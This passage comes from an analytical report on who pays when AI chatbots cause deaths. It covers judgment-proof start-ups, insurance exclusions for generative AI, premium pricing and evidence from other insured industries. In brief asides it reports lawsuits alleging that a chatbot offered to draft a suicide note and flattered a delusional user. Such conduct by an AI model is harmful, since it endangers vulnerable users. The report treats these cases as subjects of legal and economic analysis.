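The bankruptcy is only weak evidence that liability can close a dangerous business. The computing bills had already made failure likely, and the lawsuits probably hastened it. The product may also survive under a new company with fewer debts. That company would be liable for its own conduct, but at the example's average payment of $5 million, five successful claims would total $25 million, more than the cash it paid for the platform. Unless the fund adds money, buys insurance or becomes liable itself, the new company could be as judgment-proof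 as the old one.

### How large a judgment would bankrupt a large developer

Koebler argued that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but that OpenAI and Anthropic keep raising money, and that Google and Meta can subsidize chatbots with advertising. These companies can afford damages over individual suicides. Paying in full for all 100 deaths in the earlier example would cost $1.3 billion a year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024.

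A company becomes judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owes, at some point between its available cash and its total value. If damages exceed its cash, it has to borrow or sell shares. If they exceed its total value, nobody has a reason to lend to it. The table's figures are dated and give only a rough idea of the scale. The last column divides each company's value by $13 million per death.

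| Company | Available money | Value of the company | Deaths that would equal that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $96 billion in cash and securities, end of 2024 | $3 trillion, September 2025 | 231,000 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion raised in its 2025 funding round | $500 billion, October 2025 | 38,000 |
| Anthropic | $30 billion raised in February 2026 | $380 billion, February 2026 | 29,000 |

A disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion on this measure, more than three times the value of the three companies combined.

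A judgment smaller than a developer's assets might still bankrupt it. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.5 billion for interfering with a merger. Texaco's assets were worth much more than that, but it could not put up the security that Texas required during an appeal, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1987. OpenAI also has large commitments to suppliers, and in November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A judgment that frightened investors could leave OpenAI unable to meet those commitments, and the victims would then compete with its suppliers for its remaining assets.

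### When a backer has to pay

Investors in a company can normally lose only what they put in. Courts make exceptions (called piercing the corporate veil) if an owner used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own, but rarely just because the company lacks money. It would therefore be hard to sue the venture capital firms behind Character.AI just for funding it.

A backer can still be liable for what it did itself. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product and helped integrate it. A supplier can be liable if its component is defective, or if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration makes the product defective. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the start-up's wrongdoing. An investor that contributed only money, or a company that only rented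 out standard computers, would have a much better defense.

When a company goes bankrupt, the automatic halt to lawsuits usually protects only that company, so a family could continue its case against Google. A wealthy co-defendant is therefore especially valuable to the family. The risk of being sued also gives a large company a reason to check the safety of any start-up it helps, or to avoid getting involved.

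Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI shows how a start-up can lose its value before people bring claims against it. Google rehired the founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion for a license to the technology, about 60 times the cash from the two bankruptcy bids. Most of the money reportedly went to buy out shareholders. Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company gave away while insolvent, but they would have to prove that Character.AI was insolvent in 2024.

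Evidence from industrial pollution suggests that protecting a parent company from liability makes its subsidiaries less careful. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court limited when parents must pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), found that toxic emissions rose by 5–9% after the ruling at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. Those subsidiaries seem to have polluted more because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more.

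### Small firms and open-weight models

Greater liability may also move dangerous work to companies that can't pay. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for slow-developing diseases was growing, and used workers' exposure to carcinogens to measure the hazard. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.

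The study counts companies, not injuries, so it can't show that the work became more dangerous. New safety and environmental rules arrived in the same period and often burdened small firms less, which could have produced a similar pattern. In a 1998 reply to Lynn LoPucki, the law professor James White also questioned the broader claim that American companies were making themselves judgment-proof. He found little sign of it in the accounts of large public companies. The incentive that Ringleb and Wiggins describe is real, but their 20% figure is an unreliable estimate of its size.

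Character.AI's origins partly fit the pattern, since a company with far less money than Google released the product. But Noam Shazeer, one of its founders, said large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun, which suggests Google feared for its reputation at least as much as it feared lawsuits.

Open-weight models make it even easier for a small company to enter the market. Their developers publish the trained model's numerical weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Character.AI cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own, according to Adams's declaration. A rich company that publishes weights could be sued as a component supplier, but it would argue that someone else's changes caused the harm.

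In other cases a family may find nobody who can pay. The person who removed a model's safeguards may be an anonymous volunteer, and the original developer may be in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. If the victim ran the model on their own computer, there may be no operator to sue. The EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable. A developer that wanted to fix a dangerous model could not change copies people had already downloaded.

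## How insurers cover, exclude and price chatbot risk

Liability insurance can pay a family when the developer cannot. It also changes how much a developer saves by making its chatbot safer, because a fully insured developer saves only the amount its insurer cuts from its premium.

### What goes into a premium

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the claims it will pay, then adding its costs, such as commissions and claims staff, and a margin in case claims exceed the estimate. The developer in the earlier example expects to pay $45 million a year. If 70% of the premium goes to claims, full cover costs about $64 million a year ($45 million ÷ 0.7).

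Without insurance, the fix that halves the deaths saves the developer $22.5 million a year. With insurance and a 10% discount for making the fix, it saves $6.4 million. The insured developer would therefore turn down a fix costing $15 million that it would have made without insurance, a moral hazard that a bigger discount would remove.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the fix |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $22.5 million |
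| Insurance at a flat premium | Nothing |
| Insurance with a 10% discount | $6.4 million |
| Full risk-based pricing, insurer's costs and margin unchanged | $22.5 million |
| Full risk-based pricing, insurer's costs and margin halved too | $32.1 million |

A 35% discount would match the saving without insurance. But even perfect pricing only passes on existing liability, so these savings all fall far short of the fix's $100 million cost.

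Most policies also require the company to pay the first part of each loss, called a deductible or retention. The fix prevents an average of 4.5 payments a year, so with a retention of $2 million per claim, the developer would save an average of $9 million a year in addition to any discount.

To offer the right discount, an insurer has to know that the fix works, and it could check this against the claims record. The developer in the example makes about nine payments a year, and the fix would reduce that to four or five. Without the fix, a year with four or fewer payments would happen by chance only about once in 18 years, so one such year would be fairly strong evidence that the fix works. However, payments follow deaths by several years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A start-up that expects one death a decade has no useful claims record.

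Insurers could instead test the chatbot. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose using test scores as an input to the price, because AI changes too quickly for claims records to keep up. Several of them have a stake in the idea because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance on this basis. The proposal makes sense if the scores predict claims. OpenAI's published 9% failure rate on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide would not be enough, because nobody outside the company can convert it into a number of deaths.

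### Pricing a bad year

The margin for uncertainty can matter more than the average loss. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the premium as

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅

where θ covers the insurer's costs, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the charge for bearing those cases. They apply the formula to single tasks done by AI agents, but it also works for a year of claims.

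If the nine yearly payments in the example are independent, the worst 5% of years average about 16 payments, or $78 million. With θ at 20% and λ at 13%, the premium is 1.2 × $45 million + 0.13 × $78 million, or about $64 million again. Now suppose the same average loss of $45 million a year comes from a disastrous model update that costs $900 million once every 20 years, with no claims in between. The premium rises to $171 million.

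A developer facing that price would have a reason to release updates gradually, since catching a bad one early would reduce the worst-case loss. The insurer would have to check that the developer did this.

Xu and colleagues also found that accurately pricing risky actions changed who paid for losses but did not by itself prevent them. Using 1,000 records of AI agents doing programming tasks, they estimated that reviewing or blocking those actions would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A comparable insurance condition for a chatbot would require the developer to act on warnings such as the self-harm flags in Adam Raine's chats.

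Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself, because its tasks vary too much to compare. Insurers would have to cover defined jobs with limited permissions. This variation is a serious problem for an insurer pricing a single ChatGPT conversation, which might be about homework or suicide, but less so for one covering all of OpenAI's conversations together, because total yearly losses are fairly steady unless the model changes.

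### Which policy would cover a death

Companies usually buy several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim.

| Policy | Main purpose | A death linked to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury, property damage, defamation | The likeliest source of payment, unless an exclusion applies |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty products or services | Often excluded as bodily injury |
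| Cyber | Data breaches, outages, online fraud | Unlikely to pay |
| Directors and officers | Claims against managers, including shareholder suits | Usually excluded, but may pay for a shareholder suit that follows |

General liability insurance covers "bodily injury" caused by an accident, which clearly includes death but may not include a psychotic episode. Many courts, including California's, have held that emotional distress without physical injury does not count, so an insurer might dispute a claim from a user who became delusional but was not physically hurt.

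Technology errors-and-omissions insurance commonly excludes bodily injury, even though it seems like the natural policy for a software company. *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that policies other than general liability are often designed to avoid what general liability covers. Some insurers sell back a limited amount of cover for injuries that a product causes indirectly. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some insurers now also refuse to cover AI outputs under these policies.

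Cyber policies have changed least, according to Fenwick, but they mainly cover computer break-ins and fraud. Directors' policies typically exclude bodily injury, so they may not cover the Raines' claims against Sam Altman personally. They could pay if investors sued OpenAI's managers for concealing the danger.

The wording of a complaint can therefore determine which insurer pays, if any. A general liability insurer could treat the eight states' suits against OpenAI as a dispute about advertising, even though the states mention suicides.

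An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen while the policy is in force, no matter when the claim is made. If OpenAI had such a policy in April 2025, when Adam Raine died, an exclusion added in 2026 would not remove that cover. The insurer also could not raise the 2025 premium afterwards, so a payout would affect OpenAI only through later premiums.

California public policy forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so a developer ordered to pay them there would have to use its own money.

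### The generative AI exclusions

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI, so they could cover claims involving it by default. Insurers call this silent coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional clauses that remove this coverage.

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," such as defamation, from a general liability policy.
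- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes the definition of generative AI. The definition includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so ChatGPT fits it.

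CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 would affect a family suing over a suicide, and CG 40 48 would matter in a defamation case like *Walters*. A retailer with CG 40 47 in its policy loses cover for its customer-service chatbot but keeps it for injuries from wet floors and falling shelves. A chatbot developer with the same exclusion loses nearly all the cover it needs, because almost any injury claim against it arises out of generative AI.

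W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a broader "absolute" exclusion for directors', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. It bars coverage for AI use, development or deployment "by any person or entity," so it could apply even when the policyholder neither built nor chose the AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes a definition that extends beyond generative AI to machine systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a spam filter might qualify. But the exclusion isn't for general liability policies, so after a chatbot death it would mainly affect shareholder suits and claims over faulty service.

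Insurers are interested in the Verisk clauses, but it is unclear how many use them. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the defense lawyer Alana McMullin said insurers were filing a growing number of requests with state regulators to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them by July. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but his company, Testudo, sells insurance to businesses that lose their cover.

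McMullin also pointed out that there is no leading case yet on how courts will read the clauses. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in favor of cover. That could preserve cover for a company that only used AI to schedule deliveries, but it would probably not help OpenAI when ChatGPT's words caused the injury.

### Whether deliberate design can be an accident

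A developer may lose its cover even without an AI exclusion. Plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked. Hartford, Chubb and more than 20 other insurers asked a Delaware court to declare that they did not have to pay for Meta's defense.

Meta argued that any harm was accidental because it had not meant to cause addiction or depression. The insurers replied that the harm was not accidental because Meta had built the features deliberately. Judge Sheldon Rennie agreed with the insurers on February 27, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2026). He wrote that the complaints described "deliberate acts rather than accidents under the policies" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation*, 2026).

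Rennie applied California law, under which a court first decides whether the company's conduct was deliberate. If it was, the harm can still count as an accident if a further, unexpected and independent event caused it. California courts have used the example of a driver who speeds on purpose and hits another car without meaning to, where the collision is an accident even though the speeding was deliberate. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* explains that Rennie found no such event in Meta's case, because the platforms were designed to produce heavy use by young people.

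Many of the complaints accused Meta of negligence, which normally suggests an accident. Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* says Rennie focused on the conduct itself rather than that label. He relied partly on a 2024 federal appeals decision about McKesson, a drug distributor sued over opioids.

The ruling is about the cost of defending the lawsuits and does not settle whether the insurers must pay any damages, which could depend on facts that come out later. Meta had 30 days to appeal, and the ruling still stood in August, according to *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026). Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that a separate Delaware decision lets Google argue in California, rather than before Rennie, for coverage of similar suits. If a California court disagrees with him, the law could remain unsettled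 for years.

Insurers could use the same argument against OpenAI, because the Raines also blame deliberate design choices. But OpenAI would have a better answer than Meta did. Meta's features worked roughly as planned, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose the sentence in which ChatGPT allegedly offered to draft a suicide note, so that reply might count as the unexpected further event.

OpenAI could also cite *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), in which an employer had deliberately hired a man who later abused a student. The California Supreme Court held that the abuse could still be an accident from the employer's point of view. An insurer would argue that an employee makes his own choices, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's design and training.

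Alleging deliberate design helps families' lawyers avoid Section 230 and ask for punitive damages, but they may lose access to the developer's insurance. That matters little against Google, which can pay from its own funds. Against a start-up like Character.AI, the insurance might be most of the available money, so a lawyer might prefer to describe the chatbot's behavior as a malfunction.

Losing defense cover would strengthen a wealthy developer's incentive to fix the harm. At $1 million per trial, defending all 15 claims in the example would cost $15 million a year. The fix would halve that, saving the developer $7.5 million a year in legal bills that the insurer would have paid if the developer still had defense cover.

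### What the developers hold

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, the Financial Times reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. All of these sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the company, according to a Reuters summary by Dey.

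Those lawsuits were mainly about copyright. For suicide claims, $300 million would be substantial, since it would cover 60 payments of $5 million. It is not public whether the policy covers bodily injury, how much of each loss OpenAI has to pay first, or whether the premium depends on safety tests. Without those details, readers can tell little from the policy's size about how it affects OpenAI's incentive to fix rare harms.

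OpenAI had also discussed self-insurance, either by setting aside investors' money or by creating a captive, an insurer that the company owns. A captive collects premiums and pays claims like any other insurer, but the group still bears its losses. The fix in the example would therefore save a self-insured developer the full $22.5 million. A captive could also charge each product team according to its test results, which would give managers a reason to care about lawsuits they never see.

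But a company that inspects itself may be lenient. Fenwick notes that captives can pay for risks that commercial policies exclude. They can also buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and a cautious reinsurer might ask for evidence of safety, but a captive that keeps the whole risk has no reinsurer to ask for it.

Anthropic says it has less insurance than it might need. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company used some of its own money toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement because its insurance did not pay the full amount. Sellers also reports that the cost of its directors' insurance has risen and that it has promised to cover some losses of other companies without any cap. These promises, called indemnities, can make a developer liable for a business customer's losses.

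In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share-sale prospectus made public on October 26, Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). In a catastrophe, the shortage of coverage could extend to "the insurance industry in the aggregate," according to a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

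Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors who might later sue, so the warning does not show how likely such a disaster is. The warning is still consistent with what brokers say. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for the companies that make AI models. That shortage applies to very large losses. A dozen or so suicide claims a year would not exhaust insurers' capacity, although insurers may refuse to cover them for other reasons.

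### Specialist AI insurance

Some insurers now sell policies written for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people used public material to code each combination as covered, excluded, silent or not addressed. Fourteen of the 26 were products or clauses that expressly covered some AI risk.

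Leung and colleagues say their map shows what insurers advertise and should not be read as a prediction of what insurers would pay. If a product page mentioned "hallucination," meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, the coders counted hallucination as covered. The policy might be narrower, so the count of covered risks is closer to an upper limit.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. The policy mainly protects businesses when an AI model becomes less accurate, for example because conditions have changed since its training. A lender could use it if its fraud detector began to miss fraud. The policy covers a model's failure to perform as promised, which is quite different from a chatbot flattering a delusional user as its training encouraged it to.

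In April 2025, Armilla began selling AI liability insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London market, emphasizing hallucinations and broader liability. AIUC launched publicly three months later and focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks for businesses. Coalition covers the response to deepfakes, and other insurers focus on copyright or autonomous vehicles.

Testudo comes closest to covering a death like Adam Raine's. Its planned policy, as Big "I" described it, would cover bodily injury from relying on AI output or interacting with it. A clinic that put another company's chatbot on its website might be covered if the chatbot gave a patient fatal advice. But Testudo said it would not insure AI developers, or companies that customize a general model to make their own product, which would rule out OpenAI and Character.AI.

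Testudo explained that developers already have technology errors-and-omissions insurance. But those policies often exclude bodily injury, so one insurer could refuse to cover a death because it is a bodily injury, and another could refuse because the company is a developer. If the developer's general liability policy also contained the CG 40 47 exclusion, the developer would have to pay the claim itself.

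No insurer appears to advertise cover for psychological harm that a general-purpose chatbot causes to the public. Most specialist products are for businesses that use AI, and insurers usually quote premiums privately. Trout and colleagues believe large businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards.

Insurers also differ in how closely they examine the product. Trout and colleagues recommend audits, regular performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Testudo promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits." This may attract customers, but it gives the insurer less information to identify and reward the careful ones.

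Businesses that use AI are also hard to insure because most of them rely on the same few models. Suppose 100 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of a $5 million claim. Their insurer expects to pay $5 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is only about one in 2,000. If instead there is a 1% chance a year of a bad update that causes claims at all 100 clinics, the average is the same, but the insurer could owe $500 million at once, and insuring more such clinics would not reduce that risk.

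Trout and colleagues say that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. They recommend that, until insurers can measure the risk, they exclude losses from failures at those developers. For catastrophes, they suggest that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, with government support for the largest losses. Developers that share each other's losses would have a reason to inspect each other, although rivals may be unwilling to reveal how their models fail.

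### Whether exclusions strengthen the incentive

An exclusion reduces moral hazard by making the developer pay for harm that an insurer would otherwise cover. In the example, the fix would save a developer $6.4 million under a policy with a 10% discount, but $22.5 million without the policy.

The argument against exclusions is that they also remove an outsider with a financial reason to prevent harm. An insurer could require tests before agreeing to cover a model, or refuse to renew a policy after a year of heavy claims. If it covered several developers, it would know what each paid in confidential settlements and could learn which features led to claims. Without an insurer, a developer may know only about its own cases, and its managers may prefer not to look for more.

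So far, however, there is little sign that general liability insurers are doing this for chatbots. Trout and colleagues describe most insurers' AI exposure as unpriced and invisible because it falls under policies that don't mention AI. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, although in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents. An insurer can't inspect a chatbot it doesn't know it is covering. For a large developer such as Google, the exclusions therefore probably strengthen the incentive to fix rare harms.

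Exclusions may weaken a small developer's incentive to fix rare harms. Without insurance, the judgment-proof start-up in the previous section saved only $100,000 a year from a fix that halved its risk. If it had to buy full cover at a price equal to the expected claims, the same fix would cut its annual premium from $2 million to $1 million, saving it ten times as much. An exclusion would remove that extra saving, along with the insurance money for victims.

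Exclusions may also be temporary. Insurers once covered cyberattacks under policies that did not mention them. After the NotPetya attack caused heavy losses in 2017, Lloyd's told its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyberattacks. Separate cyber insurance grew alongside the exclusions. Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some companies at all. McMullin expects some insurers to charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it.

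A separate price would at least make the risk visible to the developer's managers. It might also make them more careful, depending on the discount for safety, but an insurer entering a new market may prefer to compete by offering a low premium and a short questionnaire.

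## Whether insurance pricing has reduced accidents in other industries

Risk-based pricing can make insured companies safer, but being covered for losses can make them less careful, an effect called moral hazard. Which effect is larger depends on the industry, and economists have measured this in only a few industries.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the optimistic case that an insurer does much of a regulator's work. It estimates how often accidents happen, works out which precautions are worth their cost, and charges less to customers who take them. It can also inspect premises, refuse to cover careless companies and pay for safety research. Trout and colleagues note that American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer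 also loses money when it misjudges a risk, unlike a government agency.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly spread losses among their customers and limit their own payouts. An insurer that funds safety research also helps its competitors, who pay nothing for it. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to a rival that asks for less. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged formal procedures that help customers avoid liability without making anyone safer.

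Everyone in this debate accepts that insurers sometimes reduce accidents, but they disagree about how often this happens and whether the reduction outweighs moral hazard. The ideal study would compare insured companies with similar companies that had to pay for accidents themselves. Hardly any study does this, so the meaning of each result depends heavily on what the study compared.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

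Underground fuel tanks at gas stations rust and leak, and the gasoline can reach drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage per leak, either from an insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund, financed mainly by a fuel tax. Owners typically paid state funds about $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's age or condition. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

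Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's 2004 rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and it added 10–20% after a leak. Some insurers refused to cover the oldest bare steel tanks.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

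| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to protect old tanks against rust. But Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that difference amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up.

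About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout and took more care, for example by removing old tanks. The rest came from closures, because the Michigan stations that closed had been more prone to leaks. The insurers' prices were high enough to affect these decisions. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, and Yin and colleagues estimate that doing the work a year early cost about $2,700.

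In the study, only Michigan changed its system, so anything else that happened there around 1995 could explain part of the difference. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the penalty for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. They ask other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

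More importantly for chatbots, the study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price. It shows that pricing by risk can undo much of the harm that flat-price cover does, but not that insured stations took more care than uninsured ones would have. An uninsured owner who could afford a cleanup would have had a strong reason to replace a rusting tank, but many stations were small businesses that a serious leak could bankrupt. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* argues that insurance is useful in such cases because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and agencies don't have the staff to check whether every firm follows the safety rules.

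### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Texas is a better test of what happens when companies that could escape liability have to buy coverage. Most of the state's thousands of oil and gas producers were small, and some went out of business without plugging their wells, which can then pollute groundwater. In 2001 and 2002 the state collected only a third of the penalties it imposed on producers, mostly because those that didn't pay had gone out of business with no assets.

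A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond. Nearly all bought a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer leaves behind pollution or unplugged wells. A producer with up to ten wells could use a $25,000 bond. At a typical rate of 2%, this cost $500 a year, but a producer with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay 15%, or $3,750.

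Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual license, and the renewal date depended on when they had first registered, so the timing was close to random. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, used this timing to separate the law's effect from changes in oil prices and other events. The requirement caused about 6% of producers to leave the industry, on top of the usual 9% or so a year. Those that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. The law had no measurable effect on departures among the largest fifth of producers.

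Pollution also fell. The share of departing producers that abandoned unplugged wells dropped from 7.8% before the law to 3.4% afterwards. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well's pressure, fell by 44% relative to the number of wells being drilled. These results are less certain than the one about departures because they rest on comparing the years before and after the law, but two further comparisons make them more credible. Louisiana, a neighboring oil state, had no similar sudden drop in blowouts. Violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), which summarizes the published version of the study. Small drillers are the ones that should have changed if bankruptcy had been protecting careless firms. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, adds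 that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

With a surety bond, unlike liability insurance, the insurer can demand its money back from the producer after paying the state, so the producer still bears the loss if it has any money. This leaves much less moral hazard than a liability policy. The Texas results are therefore good evidence for requiring financial backing from companies that might not be able to pay, but weak evidence for selling ordinary insurance to rich ones.

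Companies can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American wells often pass to low-revenue firms, and that owners are less likely to plug wells that have changed hands. The sale of Character.AI's app to a company less than three weeks old raises the same concern. An insurance requirement would have to apply to the new owner from the day of the sale.

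### Compulsory car insurance

Most American states made car insurance compulsory between 1970 and 1997, mainly to ensure that accident victims got paid. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) examines whether drivers became less careful once they were insured, across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

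The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. States differ in many ways that affect both insurance and deaths, so Cohen and Dehejia used only the changes in insurance that the laws produced, a method known as instrumental variables. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased traffic deaths by about 2%.

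That estimate is less certain than it looks. If the laws made drivers careless, deaths should have risen after states adopted them, but one direct estimate shows slightly fewer deaths and another slightly more, and neither is statistically significant. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum required cover. This is consistent with moral hazard, but other differences between the states could also explain it.

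Cohen and Dehejia also found that "no-fault" laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents they cause, increased deaths by about 6%. This is some of the more direct evidence that the threat of a lawsuit prevents deaths, although earlier studies of no-fault laws reached conflicting results.

The difference between tanks and cars probably comes from what insurers can observe. An insurer can check that a tank has double walls, and the walls stay in place after the owner buys the policy. Car insurers know a driver's age and past claims, but traditionally could not tell how carefully the person drove each day. Some now offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their speed and braking, which gives the insurer part of that information.

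### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for chatbots in one respect, because software and the threats to it change quickly. For years, many insurers sold it based on a questionnaire and competed on price. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, they raised premiums and began refusing to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

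It is less clear whether these demands reduced breaches. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in a 2021 report that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims and found fewer incidents at companies that used certain protections. But those companies were probably careful in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the protections helped, let alone how much the insurers did. No cyber study seems to isolate the insurers' effect as well as the Michigan study does.

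Insurers also have trouble learning from the breaches they pay for. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a breach, the company's lawyer often hires the technical investigators so the company can claim legal privilege and keep the findings from people who might sue. To protect that claim, lawyers commonly tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and some ask them not to write a report. Lawyers also restrict what investigators may tell the insurer, so the insurer pays without finding out which precaution would have prevented the loss.

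A chatbot developer's lawyers would have the same reason to control an investigation into a user's death. The family may have the transcript, but it cannot show why the model replied as it did or whether anyone had considered a fix. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for a structured technical report before settling a major claim. Developers would have reason to refuse unless a law kept such reports out of court.

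### Nuclear power

Insurers of fuel tanks and cars learn from thousands of claims, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that insurers have to judge the risk in other ways. That makes nuclear power the best comparison for a chatbot disaster that might happen once or never.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Money for victims now comes from a series of sources, each used after the one before it runs out.

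1. The owner of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this layer comes to roughly $15 billion.
3. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing more. Congress has promised to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

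The second layer gives every owner a direct financial interest in the safety of the other owners' reactors. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial plant, cost insurers about $70 million, which was too little to draw on the second layer.

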